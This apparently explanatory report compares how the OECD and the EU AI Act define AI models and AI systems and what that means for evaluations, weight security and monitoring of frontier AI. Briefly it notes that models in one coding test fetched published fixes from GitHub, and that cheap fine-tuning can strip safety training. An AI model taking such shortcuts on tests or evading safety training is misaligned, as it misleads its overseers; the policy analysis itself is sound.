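# Legal definitions of AI models and AI systems, and what they mean for oversight of frontier AI

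## What separates an AI model from an AI system, and why does it matter in law?

An AI model consists of numbers set during training and the architecture that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with the interface and other software through which they receive inputs and affect an environment. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system, and the GPT models it runs on are AI models. The two terms are almost interchangeable in everyday use, but the difference can determine who has a legal duty, because often one company trains the model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product.

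### Weights, training and compute

A model's weights are numbers, each of which represents how strongly one node of a neural network connects to another. Training sets the weights in stages, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, which takes most of the computation, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then refines the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, that attaches to them.

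Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Many laws use it as a threshold because developers can measure it, and can estimate it before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a rule about a category of product works only if someone can tell whether a given product belongs to it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, both used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

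According to the same paper, the method is weak because it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to produce capable models. Agents add a further difficulty, because the count covers only training and excludes anything a company later builds around the model.

### The parts of a coding agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting with limited human supervision. A coding agent does this with software. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that makes it work as an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the two words interchangeably for the fixed part of an agent that is not weights.

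Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a bug. The scaffold combines a system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request), any stored notes and the user's message, and passes the text to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold checks that request against its permission rules, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Without tools, the model could only respond with text. The cycle repeats until the work is done or something stops it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

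Scaffolds differ a great deal. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37, and the control logic ranged from a fixed sequence of steps to a tree search over candidate repairs. A developer can alter all of this without changing the model's weights.

A software company might extend an agent of this kind with an adapter trained on the company's own code, a database of its documentation from which the agent retrieves passages, and filters that block unsafe inputs and outputs.

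### Which parts belong to the model

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues surveyed how governments, standards bodies and researchers use the two terms. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents published up to October 2025.

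The two searches together found 83 definitions of "system" and related terms, and 43 of "model". The proportion is approximate because the totals count some definitions twice and the academic search covered only English texts. But it is consistent with the history of governance debates, which dealt with systems long before legislators began to place duties on models. The AI Act still reflects this history. It defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but leaves "AI model" itself undefined, as the conference abstract of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out.

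Sun and colleagues propose operational definitions for today's neural networks, written for non-specialists. A model is "trained parameters and their architecture". A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under their test, a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. They derived this test from a 2024 OECD description of models, which had been reworded several times. Architecture is an exception to the test. It is part of the model even though it is not trained, because the weights can't produce anything without a specification of the computations that use them.

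Applied to the coding agent, the definitions give the following result.

| Part | What it does in the coding agent | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model transforms inputs | Model |
| Architecture | Specifies the computations that use the weights | Model |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Adjusts the model to the company's code | Model |
| System prompt | Supplies standing instructions | System |
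| Retrieval database | Supplies documents while the agent runs | System, but disputed if it is external |
| Filters | Block or alter inputs and outputs | System if rule-based, disputed if trained |
| Memory | Keeps notes and history between steps | System |
| Tools | Read files, run commands, call outside services | System, but disputed at the edges |
| Control loop | Returns results to the model and starts the next step | System |

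Sun and colleagues count planning modules and tool mechanisms as system components. They do not name the control loop, but it belongs in the same category. Training data belong with the model because they shaped its weights, while documents that the agent retrieves at run time belong with the system.

An adapter and a long system prompt can both specialise a general model in one company's code. Only the company that trains the adapter has changed the model, even if another company's prompt alters the agent's behaviour more.

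### What stays disputed

Filters are the least settled entry in the table. Many are themselves neural networks. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Sun and colleagues mark trained filters as part of the model "in some cases", but elsewhere in the same paper they treat output filters and guardrails as system components. Another of their rules could resolve this by counting trained parts as one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot perform it alone. On that reading, a classifier that works by itself is a second model inside the same system.

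They also leave open whether an agent's tools and retrieved data are part of the system. This matters in practice because agents rely on other companies' software. Claude Code, for example, can connect to Slack, Jira or a database through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such links, and the agent's supplier may have no control over the connected software.

Another question is when a changed model becomes a new one. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 use one-third of the original training compute as a marker, but a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to get around a model's safety guardrails. The position paper *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* (Glukhov, 2026) argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure can settle the question, because a finite number of tests cannot prove that two models behave alike, and differently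 built networks can compute the same function. If this is right, a law that refers to "the same model" has to set its own convention for what counts as the same.

Developers' labels are of limited help in distinguishing models from systems. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and safety features. OpenAI published one for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7 in 2025, as their products grew to include more than a bare model. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues recommend that a company marketing a package that contains a model should still legally count as the provider of a model, whatever else the package includes.

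### Different parts, different companies

Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish AI models from the systems built on them. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including their changes to the system prompt and how they configured the safety constraints.

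In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, a service, partly because of the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI restored the service with better disclosure and user rights, but did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated personal data from earlier training. Changing a service does not remove what the model has already learned. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model, but a different firm running the service could not have retrained the model.

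A US settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI went further in separating the parts of a product. It restricted access to the database of faceprints without restricting the recognition algorithm. Better definitions would make clear which part an order covers, and therefore who can comply with it. Sun and colleagues, who discuss all of these cases, do not claim that better definitions would have decided them.

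The EU builds this division of labour into its law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a value chain of model providers, system providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally). The paper argues that some risks of agents are best handled at the model level. One example is preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, since otherwise every company that builds an agent on it would have to create the same safeguard.

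### Three tools of oversight

Oversight of frontier models, the most advanced ones, relies mainly on capability evaluations, the security of model weights and monitoring after release. These measures apply to different parts of the coding agent.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can cause severe harm. It targets the weights, the architecture and any adapter, but the evaluator reaches them through a scaffold, also called a harness. Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7% of the variation in results to the model and only 0.3% to the scaffold.

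Other experiments found large effects. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the weights fixed, limited how much text the model could process at once, and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. The model completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

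These results are compatible. Mature scaffolds perform about equally on average, but a tight limit or a bad match between model and scaffold can hide much of what a model can do. Liu and Han found that one harness scored 14 points higher than another with one model and 8 to 9 points lower with a different model. All of this evidence comes from programming tasks, not from tests of dangerous capabilities. In a safety test, missing a capability is the more serious error, because a malicious user can choose the better scaffold. Tools can also change what a test measures. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials, and the researchers discarded those runs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which found differences of at most 8 points, still concludes that the harness and model should be evaluated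 as a pair.

Outside evaluators are also limited by how much of the agent they can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information about the model.

Weight security protects the files that hold the weights, including any adapter. Someone who copies these files can run the model without the original system prompt, filters and permission rules, using a new scaffold or an open-source one. A developer that publishes its weights lets anyone do the same. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people can tamper with openly released weights and use them without oversight, and that release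 is irreversible.

Monitoring after release examines the running system's prompts, outputs, tool calls and their effects, none of which can be seen from the weights alone. Bengio and colleagues distinguish system monitoring, which inspects a system while it runs, from post-deployment monitoring, in which developers and governments also track wider impacts. Who can monitor depends on where each part runs. By default, Claude Code keeps the transcript of a local session on the user's machine, while the model typically runs on a provider's servers. The provider can therefore examine the requests that reach the model, and the company using the agent is better placed to see what happened to its files. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, the model's developer may see none of this activity.

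### Four questions for every law

A statute that mentions "AI models" may still regulate companies, and one that mentions "systems" may reach the model inside. The sections that follow therefore put the same questions to each law:

1. **What object does the duty attach to?** It may be a model, a system, a service or the company itself. For the coding agent, this determines whether a new tool or system prompt is within the law's reach.
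2. **Who bears the duty?** The candidates are the developer of the weights, the software company that added the adapter and tools, and the business that uses the agent.
3. **What event triggers it?** Training above a compute threshold, release, a substantial modification and a serious incident are common triggers. A duty that begins at release does not cover an agent that its developer uses only in-house.
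4. **Who can enforce it?** This includes what the authority can actually do, such as demand documents, test the model, order changes or impose a fine.

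## How does the OECD define the two?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an agreed definition of an AI system but not of an AI model. The system definition is in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, revised the definition in November 2023 and revised other parts in May 2024. The May 2024 version is still current as of December 2026. It mentions models several times, for example in its list of the phases of a system's life, but does not define them. The OECD's background papers explain the term inconsistently.

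According to *What is AI?*, the OECD's post about the revision, member countries chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible concept for policymakers.

### What changed in 2023

The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans. In a 2023 post, the OECD gave a reason for each change to it.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | The OECD's reason |
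|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not always program objectives directly |
| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input from people or machines is important to how a system operates |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | The Recommendation applies to generative AI |
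| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems continue to change after release |

An objective is explicit when a developer encodes it, for example as a score for a game-playing program to maximise. It can also be implicit in rules, as when a driving system has a rule to stop at red lights but no stated goal of avoiding accidents. Objectives can be implicit in training data too. A large language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know which objectives it has picked up. The phrase "human-defined" did not describe such systems well, but the OECD still traces every system's objectives back to a human who started its development.

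"Infers" usually refers to running a finished model on an input. An image recogniser, for example, computes a label by passing a picture's pixels through a neural network. The OECD also uses the word for the build phase, in which developers derive a model from data. The verb therefore covers both the training of a coding agent's model and the agent's later responses. This makes the definition inclusive, but it does not help to separate the work of the company that trains a model from that of the company that runs it.

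Adaptiveness bears most directly on oversight, because earlier assurances about a system's safety may no longer hold if the system changes after release. One of the OECD's examples is speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. The OECD concludes that assurances must cover all future versions of the system under all possible future data, which is much harder than assuring a static system. Automated testing during adaptation can make this somewhat easier.

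It is less clear whether a coding agent adapts in this sense if its weights stay fixed while its stored notes accumulate. The OECD associates adaptiveness mainly with systems whose models continue to evolve. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same phrase in the EU's AI Act more broadly, to include accumulated memory and learning from context. On this reading, a scaffold can make a system adaptive even if nobody retrains the model.

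### Three accounts of a model

The OECD expert group whose work informed the 2019 Recommendation described an AI system as made up of sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that turns what the sensors detect into outputs for the actuators. It used "model" more narrowly, for an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". In a self-driving car, the radar is a sensor and the engine is an actuator. The model would be the car's internal picture of the road, and the operational logic would determine when to brake.

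Sun and colleagues trace this idea to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a model of the world helps an agent predict things it cannot observe but does not choose the agent's actions. The expert group also called a model a "data object" produced by model building. This description is closer to a file of weights, which someone could copy or steal.

In its framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD (2022) gave "AI model" a category of its own. It still treated a model as a representation but added that models "interact with" real or virtual environments. Its diagram also put the AI model where the operational logic had been. Sun and colleagues conclude that the OECD merged the two concepts. The OECD itself said only that it had combined perceiving with data input, and outcomes with acting, to simplify the framework. But the diagram supports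 Sun and colleagues' reading, because inputs now go straight into the model and outputs come straight out of it.

Sun and colleagues also object that a model cannot interact with an environment, because it only produces outputs that another component, such as the coding agent's scaffold, acts on.

The 2022 framework is more helpful on responsibility. If a developer supplies the same pre-trained model to many users, the OECD considers that developer generally best placed to manage most of the model's risks. If another organisation retrains or customises the model, such as a software company that trains an adapter on its own code, many of these responsibilities would probably shift to that organisation.

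An OECD committee approved an explanatory memorandum on the revised definition in December 2023, and the OECD published it the following year. In it the OECD acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". It then describes an AI model as "a core component of an AI system" used to produce outputs from inputs. Sun and colleagues found four other senses in the same document:

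- a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data, a definition taken from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)
- an input-output function, such as a decision tree or a neural network
- a world model, which predicts how the environment will change
- a policy or Q-function, which selects or scores actions.

### Two game players

Game-playing programs show why these senses conflict. Engineers gave IBM's chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game. The OECD notes that these rules let it play legal moves, and that it found good ones largely by reasoning about how the game might continue. Such a program has a world model, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that move a in position s will lead to position s′. In chess each move has only one possible result, so the probability is always 0 or 1. A separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare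 moves.

A player trained by model-free reinforcement learning instead learns by trial and error, without learning to predict the next position. Training may produce a policy, π(s), which gives a move for each position, or a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates how well the game will turn out if the player makes move a in position s and plays well afterwards. With a Q-function, the program chooses the move with the highest value.

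Under the 2019 description, the model-free player has no model, because no part of it represents how the game changes. In the 2024 memorandum, the OECD counts the player's policy or Q-function as a model "in the more general sense of an input-output function". "Model" can therefore refer to the part of Deep Blue that predicts and to the part of the model-free player that decides.

Suppose a regulator could demand access to "the model" in each program. If the term meant a world model, Deep Blue's owner could hand over the rules of chess, and the other program's owner would have nothing to hand over. If it meant a policy, the other program's owner would have to hand over the part that determines every move.

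Large language models raise a similar problem. Sun and colleagues accept that GPT-3 after pre-training was a model of its training text. Fine-tuning makes it a better assistant but a less faithful representation of that text, for example because it produces less offensive language. If representation were the legal test, safety training could make a network less of a model. The "core component" sense avoids this problem and fits the coding agent well, but it does not settle the dispute over trained filters.

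### A commitment without enforcement

The OECD states that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility" for AI systems. In its view, humans are ultimately responsible, and each jurisdiction can make its own regulatory choices. It adds that applying the definition in a specific context may require further criteria to narrow it.

The Recommendation is not legally binding either, but it is a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. According to an OECD (2024) report to its Council, 46 governments had adhered by December 2023. They were all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

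Several of the OECD's principles are relevant to frontier oversight. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, and people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. "AI actors" (those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle) should manage risks in every phase and keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. These principles apply to systems and everyone involved with them, and no compute threshold or release date triggers a duty.

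No authority can rely on the Recommendation alone to order a capability evaluation, penalise a developer for failing to protect its weights or demand monitoring records. A government first has to put such duties into national law. The OECD does not inspect companies and follows progress mainly through a survey of national AI policies, which it updates twice a year.

### How the wording spread

The OECD's definition has had legal effect through other texts. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology published in 2022, refers to the OECD's 2019 work when describing the system lifecycle. For "model", ISO used a general definition from its earlier standards, and the OECD then quoted that definition in its 2024 memorandum.

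The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) credits both organisations in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) shows that NIST's definition refers to "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs "for a given set of objectives". The definition predates the OECD's revision and contains nothing about implicit objectives or adaptiveness.

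The EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, but it keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had removed because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The influence went both ways. The OECD timed its revision partly to encourage alignment with lawmaking in the EU and Japan, and Karathanasis observed in 2023 that the new text still resembled the European Parliament's proposed definition, except for the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness".

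The Council of Europe's convention on AI also adopted the updated definition. California's legislature borrowed the same phrases to define a "model" in SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law.

### Where agents fit

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI with the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade press, all 18 sources that the OECD reviewed for AI agents mentioned objectives and outputs, typically actions. Most also mentioned autonomy, and many mentioned influence on the environment and adaptiveness. Inference was often only implied, and only four sources mentioned data or input.

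The OECD's paper summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex tasks and work over long periods with minimal supervision. A coding agent is an AI agent under these definitions, and would become part of an agentic AI system if it delegated work to other agents.

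Osmond and Jego reject a similar distinction made by the EU's data protection supervisor, because a single system with tools can already pursue goals autonomously. Both categories are AI systems, so the distinction matters little for the OECD's purposes.

The paper also describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human intervenes, and at the highest, it acts without human involvement. A user can move a coding agent from one level to another by changing its permission settings, without altering the model.

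Osmond and Jego argue that scales of this kind misrepresent agency, which they think comes from a structural change, adding a scaffold. They say a very large model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller one in a scaffold with permission to change a database has a great deal. This is a strong objection to the G7's focus on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", since that category depends on the model's capability. It is weaker against the OECD's definition of a system, which can include the scaffold as well as the model. The levels also measure how often a person has to approve an action, which the structure does not determine.

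The mapping does not define the boundary between an agent and another company's software. PPC Land reports that the OECD named the architecture of agentic systems and accountability for them among the subjects that need further work.

### The case for open wording

The OECD has good reason to leave its terms open, because a shared definition lets countries with different legal systems align their rules while adding their own thresholds and duties. A boundary based on trained parameters would also exclude models made of hand-written rules, which the OECD's definition deliberately includes. Sun and colleagues offer more exact definitions, but these cover only today's neural networks. They accept that open wording is appropriate in a non-binding standard, but see a problem when a binding law uses it to decide who has a duty.

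This defence works well for "AI system", a term dozens of governments have agreed on. It is less convincing for "model", because the OECD's papers use the word in several senses, which can refer to different parts of the same program. A legislature that wants to place duties on models has to choose one of these senses, or write its own definition, and put it in the statute.

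## How does EU law divide duties between models and systems?

The EU's AI Act places one set of duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) and another on companies that provide or use AI systems. A company that trains a model and sells a product built on it has both sets of duties. Unlike the OECD's Recommendation, the Act is binding law in every member state. It has been in force since August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. As of December 2026, the European Commission can enforce the duties on models, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

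### Three definitions and a gap

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system, in words close to the OECD's, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems.

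Point 63 separates general models from narrow ones, but the Act does not define "AI model", so a company cannot use point 63 to determine which parts of its product are the model.

Recital 97 helps somewhat, although recitals only explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, and do not create duties. It says GPAI models should be defined and "set apart from the notion of AI systems" to provide legal certainty. It also says that models are essential components of systems, but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. This fits the coding agent well enough, but a user interface is easy to classify, and the recital does not settle the status of a trained filter.

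Under the same recital, a developer that puts its own model into its own product counts as having placed the model on the market, so the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. OpenAI could not avoid the duties for models by offering only ChatGPT and not the underlying GPT model.

Point 63 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The recital's closing sentences narrow this to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. The difference could matter for a model that a developer tests and also uses in its own operations.

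### Why the model rules came late

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as product safety law. Its central idea was a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind. The proposal banned a few practices and placed strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or grading exams. This approach works for recruitment software because the company that sells it knows what it is for.

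Assigning duties according to a system's intended purpose works badly for large language models. The developer has no single purpose in mind, and the company that later chooses one usually cannot inspect the training or change the weights. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The member states proposed rules for general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models". In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. The compromise that December put the duties for models in a separate chapter and left the structure for systems largely unchanged.

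The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models sets two tiers of duties. Every provider of a GPAI model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls GPAI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Developers that release a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but only if they do not monetise it.

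### When is a model general-purpose?

"Significant generality" is hard to measure. In July 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation in the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice companies have to plan around them.

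Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a model is likely to be a GPAI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because image and video generators can produce a wide range of content.

The compute figure comes from another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. A common approximation is

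training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation, because the examples below it were research models from universities and non-profits.

A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP fails the output part of the criterion. A speech transcription model trained with the same compute meets both parts, but it is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be a GPAI model if it is unusually general.

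### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act itself sets the second threshold. A GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing resources before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance, and a notification can arrive before the model exists. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

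Whether a model crosses the line depends partly on what the provider counts:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of any existing weights merged into the model | Training of a larger "parent" model used for distillation |
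| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Because the larger model's training compute does not count toward the smaller model's total, a developer could use a frontier model to produce a small, highly capable one that stays below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Unlike the presumption, which applies automatically, designation requires the Commission to find the model and show that it qualifies.

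A provider can also contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its precautions make the model safe, because the Commission regards precautions as a way of meeting the duties rather than grounds for exemption. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

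The compute threshold in this test stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it, but the test's other standard, "the most advanced models", rises with each new generation. More and more models will therefore exceed the threshold without being close to the frontier, and their providers will have good grounds to contest their classification.

### One model throughout its life

The European Commission acknowledges that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers keep changing their models. It therefore treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Any later development by or on behalf of the same provider counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. Glukhov argued that a law would need this kind of convention.

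One practical effect of this approach is that compute adds up across training stages. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. If the company later uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the company has to notify the Commission, even though neither stage exceeded the threshold alone.

Risk assessment also has to continue throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider with systemic-risk duties cannot assess the first release and then treat each update as too small to matter, nor can it start over by claiming that an update is a new model.

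### Who counts as the provider?

A provider is whoever develops a GPAI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be established inside or outside the EU. Companies can place a model on the market through an online interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app.

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company, which builds it into a coding agent and sells the agent in the EU. The developer is the model's provider, and the software company may be the system's provider. This holds even if the two companies made their deal outside the EU, because the model reaches the EU market inside the agent.

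The one exception is that the software company also becomes the model's provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. It would then have to document how the model was trained, despite not having trained it. This gives it a strong reason to choose a different model, which may be the purpose of the rule.

### The one-third rule

The lifecycle rule covers only the original provider. Under the Act, a different company that modifies a GPAI model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission would count the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

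Take a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The approximation above gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A third of this is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would have to train the whole model on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to exceed that.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the threshold for the model's category instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model.

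| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the original compute | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback is six times stricter for the first model and 90 times stricter for the second. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the first model would become a provider only if it did not know the original figure. Modifiers therefore have an incentive to ask the original developer for that figure, but the guidelines do not require the developer to share it.

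A company that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold takes on proportionate duties. For an ordinary GPAI model, it only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

The rule also leaves a gap between the two tiers. Suppose a second company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the model in the lower row of the table, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the criterion it is not a provider. The original developer is not responsible for the change either, because the lifecycle of its model covers only work that it did or commissioned. On a literal reading, neither company has to notify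 anyone. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company is a provider.

### Small changes with large effects

A more common objection is that compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg have pointed out that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, as has a report from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

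If a software company trained an adapter for the 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own code, it would use at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times less than the threshold. Someone could remove the model's safety training with much less compute than that. The one-third rule would treat both modifications as minor.

The European Commission has a reasonable case for its approach. Many small companies modify models, and they need a test that is simple to check. They can estimate training compute in advance as a single number, whereas nobody can list every capability that might change. A threshold relative to the original also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission adds in its published FAQ that most fine-tuning should stay below the threshold, so that developers can build on existing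 models without excessive burden. In the guidelines, it accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking" and leaves room to change it.

The European Commission argues that above the one-third threshold, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes and include them in its risk assessment. That is realistic for a developer that offers fine-tuning through its own servers, because it controls the weights and can inspect or refuse a customer's training data. It is much less realistic for a developer that has published its weights. That developer can predict that someone will remove the safety training but cannot prevent it, and the person who removes it is not a provider.

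The criterion is therefore a defensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is close to useless for testing whether a model has become more dangerous, because the modifications that matter most for safety are often among the cheapest.

### Who enforces what?

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on GPAI models, and it does so through its AI Office. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, enforce the rules for most systems.

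This split was awkward for companies that provide both models and systems. The original Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising systems whose provider had also developed the model. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, strengthened that role. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force three days later.

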